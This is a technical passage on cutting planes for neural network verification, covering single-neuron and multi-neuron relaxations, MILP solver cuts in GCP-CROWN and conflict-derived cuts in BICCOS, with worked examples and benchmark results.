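When I contains every input, the inequality is the familiar y ≤ v − l·(1 − z), and when I is empty it is y ≤ u·z. Here l and u are simply b plus the sum of the smallest or largest terms. All the other subsets give something new. For neuron a, each term has p = −1 and q = 1, and the two subsets with a single input give

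y_a ≤ 1 + x₁ and y_a ≤ 1 + x₂.

The phase variable has cancelled out. The average of these two inequalities is y_a ≤ a/2 + 1, the upper side of the triangle, so together they are stronger than the triangle. For neuron b, the same calculation gives y_b ≤ 1 + x₁ and y_b ≤ 1 − x₂. Therefore

f = 2.5 − y_a − y_b ≥ 2.5 − (1 + x₂) − (1 − x₂) = 0.5,

and the property follows at the root without a split. The cut y_a + y_b ≤ 2 from the background section turns out to be the sum of two single-neuron cuts.

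These cuts contain network inputs, but the matrix form in the previous section has no columns for them. One extra matrix for the inputs is enough. Its term is added to the linear function of x at the end of the backward pass.

The triangle can be much looser than it is here. Anderson and colleagues consider a neuron that adds up an even number n of inputs, each between −γ and γ. When the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, they sum to 0, and the tightest convex relaxation allows only the output 0. The triangle allows outputs up to γn/2, so its error grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

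### Finding one violated inequality among 2ⁿ

A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ inequalities, one for each subset I of its inputs. Anderson and colleagues prove that none of them is redundant. They also prove that, together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v, the inequalities are as tight as possible for one neuron over a box of inputs, because every corner of the resulting region has z equal to 0 or 1. But no solver can hold the complete list for a neuron with many inputs. The Base network in the oval20 benchmark has a layer in which each neuron has 1,024 inputs, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, inequalities.

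A verifier needs only the inequalities that the current fractional solution violates, and it can find the most violated one in time proportional to n. Each input contributes either wᵢxᵢ − pᵢ·(1 − z) or qᵢ·z to the right-hand side, independently of the others. Taking the smaller contribution for every input therefore gives the smallest of the 2ⁿ right-hand sides. If y does not exceed that value, the solution satisfies the whole family.

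At the root of the example, the relaxation's solution was x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, y_a = 1.5 and z_a = 3/4. The two possible contributions are:

| Input | If it is in I | If it is not in I | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0 + 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The smallest right-hand side is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which is less than 1.5, so the set I contains only x₂ and the violated inequality is y_a ≤ 1 + x₂. A cutting-plane algorithm adds this inequality, solves the relaxation again and repeats the search at the new solution.

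The program can also get the same tightness by holding a separate copy of the inputs for each neuron, split into one part for the active phase and one for the inactive phase. This needs only a few inequalities per input, but the number of variables grows with the product of the widths of neighbouring layers.

Anderson and colleagues compared these options in Gurobi on two small classifiers of handwritten digits, each with 692 ReLUs. They used 100 robustness problems per network and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The table gives geometric means of the solution times, which reduce the influence of extreme values.

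| Formulation | Standard training | Training that favours small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Four ReLU inequalities, no cuts | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Four ReLU inequalities, Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Copied inputs, Gurobi's own cuts | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Four ReLU inequalities, single-neuron cuts only | 174 s | 9 s |

On the first network, Gurobi timed out on every problem without cuts and on 79 with its own cuts. Solving with the single-neuron cuts was about seven times faster than with Gurobi's own cuts on the first network and nearly fifty times faster on the second, where training had left 73 per cent of the ReLUs stable, compared with 28 per cent in the first. Both networks are tiny by current standards, and every run used a linear programming solver.

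### Active sets of multipliers

De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, made the single-neuron cuts usable on a GPU. They give every constraint a multiplier, as in the previous section, which produces exponentially many multipliers. But any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the method can store a small "active set" and treat the rest as zero.

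The method starts with the multipliers of the ordinary relaxation and an empty active set. At each step it does the following:

1. It minimises the Lagrangian over the intervals of the neurons' outputs and phase variables, which is quick because the Lagrangian is linear in them.
2. At the resulting point, it finds the most violated single-neuron inequality for each neuron, with the linear-time search above, and adds its multiplier to the active set. It does this only in the first few steps of each round.
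3. It moves all the stored multipliers in the direction that raises the bound.

The method can run a few steps on an easy subproblem and many on a hard one. Its memory use grows with the active set. De Palma and colleagues also describe a second algorithm that avoids this growth but considers a smaller range of multipliers.

De Palma and colleagues also found a weakness in the original inequalities. Anderson and colleagues derive the constants from the intervals of the individual inputs, but a verifier often has tighter bounds l and u on the neuron's total input. Suppose a later neuron in the example has the input y_a + y_b − 1. Each output lies between 0 and 2, so adding the intervals gives u = 3, although the true maximum is 1. A relaxation that uses only the looser constants can be weaker than the triangle. De Palma and colleagues therefore keep the four ReLU inequalities with the best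 available l and u, and add the other inequalities to them.

The tighter relaxation greatly reduced branching. Zhang and colleagues list published results for the oval20 benchmark, which has 100 robustness properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep. On Base, the active-set method averaged about 12,000 branches and 382 seconds per property, and ran out of time on 7 per cent of the properties. An earlier GPU method that used the triangle relaxation and the same rule for choosing neurons averaged about 195,000 branches and 808 seconds, and ran out of time on 20 per cent. But β-CROWN, which also uses only the triangle relaxation, averaged 118 seconds despite exploring about 208,000 branches, seventeen times as many as the active-set method, because each branch took much less time. It left 3 per cent of the properties undecided.

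Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, offer a compromise between the triangle and the complete family. They divide a neuron's inputs into groups and treat the weighted sum of each group as a single input. With ten groups there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets to consider, however many inputs the neuron has. One group per input recovers the tightest relaxation, and fewer groups give a smaller but looser program.

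### Several neurons of one layer

Even the tightest relaxation of each neuron can miss how two neurons constrain each other. To see this in the example, change the output to

f = 1.5 + x₁ − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b),

where x₁ reaches the output through a connection that skips the hidden layer. The true minimum is again 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the single-neuron cuts allow y_a = 1 and y_b = 1, which gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The triangles alone also give −0.5, so this time the single-neuron cuts achieve nothing.

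The missing information is that a and b cannot both be large. Each of them ranges from −2 to 2, but x₁ and x₂ stay within their limits only if |a| + |b| ≤ 2. In the plane of a and b, the possible inputs therefore form a diamond. The axes divide it into four triangular pieces, one for each combination of phases, and within each piece both ReLUs are linear. Any linear inequality that holds at the corners of all the pieces then holds everywhere. There are only five corners:

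| a | b | y_a + y_b | 1 + (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third column never exceeds the fourth, which proves the cut

y_a + y_b ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2.

Adding the upper bounds from the two triangles gives only y_a + y_b ≤ 2 + (a + b)/2, which is looser than the cut by 1 everywhere. Since (a + b)/2 = x₁, the cut implies that the new output is at least 1.5 + x₁ − (1 + x₁) = 0.5. The cut's validity depends on the joint limit |a| + |b| ≤ 2. If a and b could both reach 2, y_a + y_b would be 4 while the right-hand side of the cut would be only 3.

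A group of k neurons has up to 2ᵏ pieces, and computing the exact convex hull of their union quickly requires too much computation as k grows. *PRIMA* (2021) instead approximates the hull in polynomial time and produces fewer constraints. It also covers activation functions other than ReLU. On ReLU networks, it verified robustness for up to 14 per cent more images than earlier methods. This gain was for incomplete verification, which does not use branching to close the remaining gap.

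MN-BaB, a verifier that Ferrari, Müller and colleagues published in 2022, uses these multi-neuron constraints within branch-and-bound. The constraints fit the general form of a cut. The one in the example has two entries of 1 in the matrix G for the outputs and two entries of −1/2 in the matrix H for the inputs. It uses no phase variables, and all its neurons are in the same layer.

The constraints were not clearly more effective than faster branching. Zhang and colleagues ran MN-BaB with a limit of 600 seconds on four CIFAR-10 networks that are hard to verify. It proved between 35 and 49 per cent of the images robust, and did not prove more than β-CROWN on any of the four networks. It did better in the 2022 competition, where it came second on the oval21 benchmark by verifying 19 of 30 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, verified 25 with the help of cuts from a MILP solver.

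### Cuts by rounding

A MILP solver derives most of its cuts without using the fact that the program describes a neural network. It takes a weighted sum of some of the constraints and then applies the requirement that certain variables be integers.

The background section mentioned two neurons with inputs x₁ − 0.5 and −x₁ − 0.5, which can never both be active. Each input ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. For the first neuron, the ReLU inequalities give

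0 ≤ y₁ ≤ (x₁ − 0.5) + 1.5·(1 − z₁), and therefore x₁ ≥ −1 + 1.5z₁.

For the second, they give −x₁ ≥ −1 + 1.5z₂ in the same way. Adding the two inequalities eliminates x₁ and leaves 0 ≥ −2 + 1.5·(z₁ + z₂), or

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 4/3.

The relaxation can't give a tighter bound, since x₁ = 0 allows z₁ = z₂ = 2/3. But in a true solution both variables are integers, so their sum is also an integer, and the solver can round the right-hand side down to get z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. This is a Chvátal–Gomory cut, and it means that at most one of the neurons is active. The derivation also works when the two neurons are in different layers.

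Most useful combinations also contain continuous variables, which a solver cannot simply round. Mixed-integer rounding handles these. As an example, take neuron a again. Since x₁ is at most 1, the fourth ReLU inequality gives

y_a ≤ 1 + x₂ + 2·(1 − z_a).

Let s = 1 + x₂, which is never negative. Let r = 2z_a − y_a, the slack in the inequality y_a ≤ 2z_a, which is never negative either. Substituting y_a = 2z_a − r and dividing by 4 gives

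z_a − t ≤ 1/2, where t = (r + s)/4 ≥ 0.

Now consider the two values that z_a can really take. If z_a = 1, then t is at least 1/2. If z_a = 0, then t may be anything from 0 upwards. In both cases

z_a ≤ 2t.

Putting back the definitions of t, r and s turns this into 2z_a ≤ (2z_a − y_a) + (1 + x₂), which is

y_a ≤ 1 + x₂.

Rounding therefore gives the same inequality that Anderson and colleagues derive from the neuron's geometry. The root's fractional solution has z_a = 3/4 and t = 1/4. It satisfies z_a − t ≤ 1/2 with equality but violates z_a ≤ 2t, so the cut removes it.

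In general, if z is an integer, t ≥ 0 and z − t ≤ k + φ, where k is an integer and 0 < φ < 1, then z − t/(1 − φ) ≤ k. A Gomory mixed-integer cut applies the same kind of rounding to an equation that the simplex method produces at a fractional optimum. Using this equation guarantees that the cut removes that optimum.

Some verifiers look directly for relations between neuron phases. Venus, a verifier from 2020, searches for dependencies such as "if the first neuron is active, the second is inactive" and passes them to a MILP solver as cuts. General MILP solvers are less selective and try many combinations of constraints, including ones that no verifier designer would think of.

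### CPLEX finds cuts while the GPU branches

Zhang and colleagues turned to solver cuts for GCP-CROWN after a simple baseline did unexpectedly well in their tests. The baseline gave Gurobi the best bounds l and u that bound propagation can compute and let it solve the whole mixed-integer program. On the 2021 competition's oval21 benchmark, it verified 15 instances, compared with 11 for the best competitor. It explored far fewer branches than the specialised verifiers. They traced its success to the cuts that Gurobi generated before branching, which often settled an instance almost by themselves.

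Their verifier therefore runs two processes in parallel. One writes the verification problem as a mixed-integer program and starts a CPLEX solver on the CPU for each rival label. Gurobi is usually faster on these problems, but it cannot export its cuts. CPLEX runs with all its branching features switched off, so it only solves the root relaxation and adds cuts. Meanwhile, the main process runs branch-and-bound with bound propagation on the GPU, without waiting for CPLEX. At every iteration, it adds any new cuts to the list that all subproblems share. Until the first cuts arrive, the verifier behaves like β-CROWN.

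All these cuts come from the root problem, so the subproblems can share one list of them. A subproblem is the root problem with some phases fixed, so each of its integer solutions is also an integer solution of the root. A cut that keeps all of the root's integer solutions therefore keeps all of the subproblem's. If CPLEX were allowed to branch, it could also derive cuts that rely on the phases fixed in one branch, and these might be invalid in others. The drawback of using only the root is that the constants in the cuts come from the root's bounds l and u, even deep in the tree, where a subproblem may have much tighter bounds.

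The delay before good cuts arrive also changes the best order of work. Most verifiers take the subproblem with the lowest lower bound first. When GCP-CROWN has more open subproblems than fit in one GPU batch, it takes those with the highest lower bounds, which are closest to being proved. These need few cuts or none, so GCP-CROWN can settle them while CPLEX is still generating cuts. Splitting the hardest subproblems early would create many descendants before any cuts were available to help with them. For the same reason, GCP-CROWN starts with the rival label that is easiest to rule out, which gives CPLEX more time on the harder labels.

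### What solver cuts achieved in 2022

GCP-CROWN with solver cuts was the first verifier to decide every oval20 property within the one-hour limit. The table compares its averages with those of β-CROWN.

| Network | β-CROWN: time | β-CROWN: branches | With solver cuts: time | With solver cuts: branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118.23 s | 208,018 | 4.07 s | 2,581 |
| Wide | 78.32 s | 116,913 | 3.02 s | 2,095 |
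| Deep | 5.69 s | 41 | 3.87 s | 111 |

β-CROWN took 29 times as long as the new verifier on Base, mostly because of a few very hard properties. It timed out on three of the 100, each counted as 3,600 seconds. These three make up about 91 per cent of its total time, and the other 97 averaged about 10.5 seconds. So solver cuts helped moderately on the typical property and decisively on the hardest. The new verifier took only a few minutes on even its slowest property. On Deep, where β-CROWN already solved everything with a few dozen branches, the cuts did not reduce branching.

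Combining CPLEX with bound propagation also worked much better than using a solver alone. The Gurobi baseline averaged 336 seconds on Base and timed out on three properties, although it needed only about 8,500 branches.

The oval21 benchmark is harder. Three of its 30 instances have known counterexamples, so at most 27 can be verified. GCP-CROWN with solver cuts verified 23. Venus2, the successor to Venus, verified 17, and α,β-CROWN verified 11 in the 2021 competition, before it had cuts. (The GCP-CROWN paper gives its own result as 22 in the text but 23 in the table. The table's timeout rate of 13.33 per cent, or four instances, supports 23.)

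Part of this gap came from other improvements to the software and hardware. Zhou and colleagues later ran both methods on the same machine, using the 30 instances that the 2022 competition had drawn from the benchmark. β-CROWN verified 20, and the version with solver cuts verified 25. The cuts still clearly helped, but they added five instances rather than the twelve suggested by the comparison with the 2021 competition.

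A third group of tests used seven networks, most of them adversarially trained, with 200 images per network. In the 2022 experiments, solver cuts raised the share of images proved robust by 1.5 to 6 percentage points on every network. In the later rerun, they raised it by 1.5 to 5 points on six networks and lowered it by half a point on the seventh.

### How much the cuts tighten the bound

Zhang and colleagues examined the cuts on the oval21 benchmark. Its 30 instances have nine rival labels each, which makes 270 properties. Bound propagation alone proved most of them, and 39 hard ones remained. For each of these, CPLEX supplied between 318 and 4,162 cuts, with a mean of 1,683.

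Before any branching, the mean lower bound on the 39 properties was −2.54. More than a thousand cuts raised the bound by an average of 0.51, only about a fifth of the distance to zero. The smallest gain was 0.04 and the largest was 1.54. The cuts were enough to prove four properties at the root, but the other 35 still needed branching.

The small improvement at the root can still explain the large effect on the search, because every subproblem uses the same cuts. Each split also raises the bound, so the cuts may let the verifier discard subproblems a few levels higher in the tree. Removing ten levels from a full binary tree would make it about a thousand times smaller.

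The structure of the solver's cuts suggests why the geometric cuts were not enough. Nearly all of the solver's cuts connected several layers, whereas a single-neuron cut connects a neuron only with the layer before it and a multi-neuron constraint stays within one layer. Of the 65,647 cuts, 65,197 contained at least one input of the network, about 51,600 contained the output of some neuron, and about 23,600 contained a neuron's input. A typical cut therefore relates the phases of neurons in different layers to particular pixels of the image. Zhang and colleagues did not test the cuts within single layers separately, so their results do not prove that the connections between layers make the cuts strong.

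### Networks too large for the solver

CPLEX has to solve the root relaxation before it has a fractional solution to cut off. This linear program contains every weight of the network as a coefficient, and a convolutional layer repeats its weights at every position in the image. The networks in oval20 and oval21 are small enough that CPLEX can solve it in seconds.

Zhou and colleagues tried the same approach on image classifiers with 5.4 million to more than 30 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. CPLEX did not finish solving the first relaxation within the 200-second limit, so it never started generating cuts. On the 2024 competition's benchmarks for these two datasets, the average number of solver cuts was zero, compared with about 5,600 on oval21.

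Without cuts, GCP-CROWN falls back on ordinary branching, but starting CPLEX and checking for its results still takes a few seconds. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it verified 119 instances, the same number as β-CROWN, but took 19 seconds on average, compared with 15 for β-CROWN. On Tiny ImageNet, it verified 134 instances, one fewer than β-CROWN.

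## Turning a verified subproblem into a cut

Branch-and-bound works on networks that are too large for CPLEX, and every subproblem it verifies yields a cut without further optimisation. Zhou and colleagues built their method BICCOS on such cuts. The inequality is about fifty years old and easy to derive, but in its plain form it does not help the search that produced it.

### Counting the literals that hold

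Suppose the verifier has fixed the neurons in a set Z⁺ as active and those in a set Z⁻ as inactive, and the resulting subproblem has a non-negative lower bound. Let k be the total number of literals. For any choice of phases, the number of these literals that hold is

Σ_{i in Z⁺} zᵢ + Σ_{i in Z⁻} (1 − zᵢ).

When every phase variable is 0 or 1, this count is k inside the verified subproblem and at most k − 1 outside it. All counterexamples lie outside, so the verifier may require the count to be at most k − 1. Since k = |Z⁺| + |Z⁻|, the number |Z⁻| cancels and leaves

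Σ_{i in Z⁺} zᵢ − Σ_{i in Z⁻} zᵢ ≤ |Z⁺| − 1.

The cut also holds when a neuron's input is exactly zero, even though its phase variable can then take either value. The bound on the subproblem covers such inputs, so a counterexample must strictly violate at least one literal. The phase variable of that literal's neuron then has only one possible value, which satisfies the cut.

The three verified leaves of the two-neuron example give these cuts:

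| Verified subproblem | Cut |
|---|---|
| a inactive | −z_a ≤ −1, or z_a ≥ 1 |
| a active, b inactive | z_a − z_b ≤ 0 |
| a active, b active | z_a + z_b ≤ 1 |

An equivalent way to write the general cut is

Σ_{i in Z⁺} (1 − zᵢ) + Σ_{i in Z⁻} zᵢ ≥ 1.

The left-hand side measures how far the phases are from satisfying all the literals. It is zero when every literal holds, and the cut requires it to be at least 1.

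### Fifty years of the same inequality

With N phase variables, each complete assignment of phases is a corner of the N-dimensional unit cube. Fixing k of the variables selects a face, and the cut removes the corners of that face and keeps all the others. For three neurons that cannot all be active in a counterexample, the cut z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≤ 2 removes only the corner (1, 1, 1), and its boundary passes through the three neighbouring corners. *Canonical Cuts on the Unit Hypercube* (Balas and Jeroslow, 1972) studies inequalities of this kind. Maculan, de Souza and Macambira (2005) described them in terms of distance, showing that they correspond one to one with cuts built from spheres and cylinders.

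Integer-programming solvers did not learn such cuts from their own searches until much later. Achterberg (2005) wrote in *Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* that solvers still commonly discarded infeasible subproblems without learning from them. Solvers for logical formulas already learned from such failures, and several groups independently brought the idea to integer programming. Mexi, Berthold and colleagues (2024), in *Cut-based Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming*, credit Davey and colleagues (2002), Sandholm and Shields (2006), and Achterberg. Sandholm and Shields called the technique nogood learning, where a nogood is a combination of values that no solution can contain.

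In Achterberg's first results, conflict analysis halved the number of nodes (in the geometric mean) on problems that had a solution, but increased the total time by 15 per cent. On infeasible problems from chip verification, it reduced the number of nodes by 90 per cent and the time by 60 per cent. A neural network property that holds also becomes an infeasible problem when f < 0 is added as a constraint, so the chip results are the closer precedent.

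A verifier that splits only on ReLU phases also avoids a complication that general solvers face, because its conflicts contain only binary variables. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017), a survey, notes that conflicts are harder to express when they involve continuous or general integer variables. Ruling out a conflict such as "x ≤ 3 and w ≥ 7" requires an either-or condition that no single linear inequality captures. The open-source solver SCIP therefore generates a linear constraint from a conflict only if all the variables in the conflict are binary.

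The cut is closely related to the rounding cuts of the previous section. In the example, the relaxation has y_a ≤ 2z_a and y_b ≤ 2, so

f ≥ 2.5 − 2z_a − 2 = 0.5 − 2z_a.

At z_a = 0, this is the bound of 0.5 that verified the subproblem "a inactive". A counterexample has f < 0, so z_a > 1/4. Because z_a is an integer, the verifier can strengthen this to z_a ≥ 1.

Some solvers keep the inequality from before the rounding. *Experiments with Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (Witzig, Berthold and Heinz, 2016) shows how the multipliers that prove a subproblem infeasible also combine the original constraints into one inequality that holds in every subproblem. This inequality cannot tighten the relaxation, which already implies it, but the solver can use it to deduce tighter limits on individual variables. On instances chosen because they produced many conflicts, SCIP took 17 per cent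 less time and needed about a quarter fewer nodes with both kinds of learned constraint than with ordinary conflict analysis. Mexi and colleagues also round at intermediate steps of the derivation, which improved SCIP's running time, node count and number of solved instances.

### Verified does not mean impossible

A verified subproblem contains no counterexample, but it may still contain safe inputs, as "a inactive" does in the example. The cut z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 in Zhou and colleagues' paper therefore shows only that no counterexample has both neurons inactive, although they call the subproblem infeasible and describe the cut as showing that the two neurons cannot both be inactive. Elsaleh and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by making the undesired output part of the query, so that a conflict follows from the network and the undesired output together.

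Some conflicts are impossible combinations of ReLU states, such as the dependencies that Venus searches for. A cut from a verified subproblem has the same form as a cut from one of these conflicts.

Removing safe inputs can change the minimum. For example, suppose a network has one neuron, whose input is −x₁, and the output f = 2 − ReLU(−x₁), with x₁ between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 1, at x₁ = −1. The subproblem in which the neuron is active has a positive lower bound of 1, so the verifier may add the cut z ≤ 0, which forces the neuron to be inactive. The remaining inputs have x₁ ≥ 0, where f is always 2. The cut therefore raises the minimum from 1 to 2 without changing its sign.

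If the true minimum is negative, the cuts cannot change it, because the input that attains it is a counterexample and the cuts keep every counterexample. Otherwise, the exact minimum after adding the cuts is non-negative, possibly infinite. Its sign therefore gives the right answer in both cases.

Optimisation has a similar rule for solutions that cannot improve on the best known one. Kılınç Karzan, Nemhauser and Savelsbergh derive the same inequality from discarded nodes in *Information-Based Branching Schemes for Binary Linear Mixed Integer Problems*, and note that it may remove feasible solutions, but none better than the best known. Tahernejad and Ralphs (2025) call an inequality with this property an "improving valid inequality" in *Valid Inequalities for Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization Problems*. In verification, the fixed threshold of zero replaces the best known value.

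Cuts are easier to manage in a verifier working on one property because the threshold is fixed, so the verifier never needs to delete cuts that have gone out of date. In an optimisation solver, a conflict that depends on the best known value becomes relatively weaker each time the solver finds a better solution. Witzig and colleagues therefore store that value with the conflict and delete the conflict once the value is sufficiently out of date (5 per cent in their experiments).

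### Cuts that rest on earlier cuts

BICCOS uses its existing cuts when it bounds new subproblems and then derives further cuts from the subproblems it verifies. A cut may therefore depend on a long chain of earlier ones, but the chain is sound by induction.

The list of cuts starts empty, so it removes no counterexample. Suppose every cut on the list keeps all counterexamples, and the verifier uses these cuts to find a non-negative lower bound for some subproblem S. A counterexample in S would satisfy the network's equations, the literals of S and all the cuts on the list, so it would be a solution of the relaxation with f < 0, which contradicts the bound. So S contains no counterexample, and the new cut from S also keeps all counterexamples.

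The argument requires the verifier to prove a subproblem before adding its cut. The version of the example with the constant 1.5 has a counterexample with a inactive and b active. Suppose a faulty verifier adds the cut for "a inactive, b active", which is z_b − z_a ≤ 0, before proving that subproblem. In the subproblem "a inactive", this cut forces z_b = 0. Both outputs are then 0 and f = 1.5, so the verifier adds z_a ≥ 1. This second cut excludes every subproblem with a inactive, including "a inactive, b active", so it appears to confirm the first. The proof of each cut now relies on the other, and both cuts remove the counterexample.

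A verifier that bounds thousands of subproblems at once can avoid circular proofs by giving each batch only the cuts proved before the batch began. It can delete an old cut to save memory without invalidating the cuts derived using it, because those cuts still hold for every counterexample. But if an old cut turns out to be false, every cut derived using it is no longer proved.

### No effect in the same tree

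Any other open subproblem in the tree that produced the cut shares part of its path from the root with the verified subproblem. The two paths separate at some split, where one fixes a neuron as active and the other fixes it as inactive. At least one of the k literals is therefore false throughout the open subproblem. The literals then sum to at most k − 1 even if the remaining phase variables are fractional, so the cut already holds there.

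The same is true of all descendants of the open subproblem, because they inherit its literals. Kılınç Karzan and colleagues likewise observe that in integer programming, a conflict that becomes inactive at a node stays inactive below it. Zhou, Brix and colleagues therefore warn in *BICCOS*, the slides for their paper, that adding the cut alone does not improve verification.

The remedy is to strengthen the cut by removing literals from the conflict while the bound stays non-negative, or to use the cut in a different search tree. A strengthened cut affects another subproblem only if every literal on which the two paths disagree has been removed, because a single remaining one makes the cut hold automatically. The cut then restricts whichever of its neurons the other subproblem has not yet fixed.

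Suppose a tree splits neuron 1 first. Where neuron 1 is inactive, the tree splits neuron 2, and then splits neuron 3 if neuron 2 is active. Where neuron 1 is active, it splits neuron 3 next. The verifier proves the subproblem "1 inactive, 2 active, 3 inactive", which gives the cut z₂ − z₁ − z₃ ≤ 0. It then finds that the literal "1 inactive" was unnecessary for the proof, which shortens the cut to z₂ − z₃ ≤ 0.

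| Other subproblem | Neurons on which the paths disagree | Full cut becomes | Shortened cut becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inactive, 2 inactive | 2 | z₃ ≥ 0, no effect | z₃ ≥ 0, no effect |
| 1 inactive, 2 active, 3 active | 3 | 0 ≤ 0, no effect | 0 ≤ 0, no effect |
| 1 active, 3 active | 1 and 3 | z₂ ≤ 2, no effect | z₂ ≤ 1, no effect |
| 1 active, 3 inactive | 1 | z₂ ≤ 1, no effect | z₂ ≤ 0, so neuron 2 is inactive |

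The third row shows that dropping the literal at which the paths separate may not be enough, because both sides can later split the same neuron and fix it in opposite phases. In the last row, the shortened cut fixes the phase of a neuron that the other subproblem has not split. If that subproblem had already fixed neuron 2 as active, the cut would have excluded the subproblem. If two or more of the cut's neurons were unfixed, the cut would remain an inequality between their phase variables and might not raise the bound.

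The subproblem in the second row is the sibling of the verified one, and strengthening can rarely help it. The verifier split their common parent because the first k − 1 literals were not enough for a proof. Dropping any of those literals gives an even larger subproblem, so the final literal has to stay. Kılınç Karzan and colleagues therefore save work by fixing the last literal before searching for a shorter conflict. A verifier that has since found new cuts or better multipliers is an exception, because it might now be able to prove the parent.

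### Why long cuts are weak

A cut with k literals removes a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all phase assignments. Its effect on the relaxation shrinks even faster as k grows. The relaxed phase variables range over the whole unit cube, and the cut removes only the corner where the total violation of the literals is less than 1, which has volume 1/k!.

| Literals | Fraction of phase assignments removed | Volume removed from the relaxed cube |
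|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 (all but one face) |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/120 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/3,628,800 |

A fractional solution violates a cut with k literals only if its z values are, on average, within 1/k of the phases the literals specify. With ten literals, for example, z would typically have to be above 0.9 for the active neurons and below 0.1 for the inactive ones.

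Plain cuts from a large search are even longer. The highest average tree size given in the background section is 64,000 subproblems. A tree of that size has about 32,000 leaves, at an average depth of at least about 15. A cut with 15 literals removes about one phase assignment in 33,000 and less than a trillionth of the cube's volume.

Zhou and colleagues prove that dropping literals always gives a stronger cut. If the remaining literals have a total violation of at least 1, restoring the others cannot lower the total, because no violation is negative. Every point that satisfies the shorter cut therefore satisfies the longer one, even when the phase variables are fractional. The converse is false, since z_a = z_b = 3/4 satisfies the cut z_a − z_b ≤ 0 but not the shorter cut z_b ≥ 1.

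That point is also the root solution of the example, so adding z_a − z_b ≤ 0 leaves the root bound at −0.5. The cut z_a + z_b ≤ 1 also has two literals, but the root solution violates it, since 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. This cut gives y_a + y_b ≤ 2·(z_a + z_b) ≤ 2 and raises the root bound to 0.5, so a new search would finish without splitting. A cut's length is therefore only a rough guide to its strength, which also depends on where the fractional solution lies.

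A long cut can also become useful when combined with another cut. If the verifier adds z_a ≥ 1 alongside z_a − z_b ≤ 0, they imply z_b ≥ 1, and the root bound rises to 0.5. Bound propagation reaches this value with a multiplier of 4 on the first cut and 2 on the second.

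## Shortening learned cuts and finding them early

A learned cut affects other subproblems only if the verifier can remove some of its literals or use it in a different search tree. BICCOS tries to shorten the conflict from each subproblem it verifies, and before the main search it grows several small trees that share their cuts.

### Which literals to drop

A conflict with ten literals has more than a thousand subsets, and testing each one takes a separate bound computation. BICCOS instead makes one guess and tests it. Zhou and colleagues process a verified subproblem as follows:

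1. Give each literal an influence score, which is the amount by which the lower bound rose when the search added that literal. The search has already recorded these bounds.
2. Keep every literal whose split condition has a positive multiplier.
3. Of the other literals, drop those with the lowest scores. The experiments used a drop setting of 50 per cent.
4. Compute a new lower bound with only the remaining literals and the cuts already on the list. If the bound is non-negative, add the shorter cut.
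5. Repeat with the shorter conflict until the bound becomes negative.
6. Merge pairs of cuts where possible.

The published experiments used only one round, so they never reached the repetition in step 5.

The paper's text and pseudocode differ on step 3. According to the text, BICCOS drops half of the literals with a zero multiplier. In the pseudocode, it drops the literals that have a zero multiplier and a score below the median for all literals. If six of ten literals have a zero multiplier, the first rule drops three and the second drops between one and five. Under either rule, at least half of the literals remain after a round.

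In the two-neuron example, the tree that splits a first has a bound of −0.5 at the root, −0.5 at "a active" and 0.5 at "a active, b inactive". The literal "a active" therefore scores 0 and "b inactive" scores 1. Both multipliers can be zero at the best bound, so BICCOS drops "a active" and tests "b inactive" alone:

f ≥ 2.5 − (a/2 + 1) − 0 = 1.5 − a/2 ≥ 0.5.

The test succeeds, and the cut z_a − z_b ≤ 0 becomes z_b ≥ 1.

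The other leaf, "a active, b active", has the same scores, but "b active" alone has a bound of −0.5, so the test fails and BICCOS adds no cut. If z_a ≥ 1 is already on the list from the subproblem "a inactive", it forces a to be active, just as the dropped literal did. The bound on "b active" then rises to 0.5 and the test passes. Short cuts can therefore make later conflicts easier to shorten.

With a single round, BICCOS tests dropping a set of literals only as a whole. If dropping five literals makes the bound negative, it does not check whether it could have dropped two.

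Merging applies to cuts that differ only in the phase of one neuron. For example, adding z_a + z_b ≤ 1 and z_a − z_b ≤ 0 gives 2z_a ≤ 1, so z_a ≤ 0 because z_a is an integer. The merged cut is stronger than the original pair, which allows z_a = z_b = 1/2. Two verified siblings always produce such a pair, but merging their full cuts only gives the conflict of their parent, which has no effect elsewhere in the same tree. Merging becomes useful within that tree once shortening has removed some of the other literals.

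### Why a zero multiplier is not enough

Zhou and colleagues warn that BICCOS should not drop every literal with a zero multiplier, because a zero means only that the literal contributes nothing to the bound in the current optimisation.

The example shows how a literal can matter even when its multiplier is zero. Fixing a neuron's phase adds a condition on its input, but it also replaces the neuron's triangle with an exact line. The multiplier measures only the effect of the condition. In the subproblem "a inactive", let τ be the multiplier of the condition a ≤ 0. The bound is

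g = 1.5 − |0.5 − τ| − |0.5 + τ|,

which equals 0.5 for every τ between 0 and 0.5. The optimiser can therefore leave τ at zero. But if the verifier drops the literal, the triangle returns and the bound falls to the root's −0.5. The improvement came entirely from setting the neuron's output to 0.

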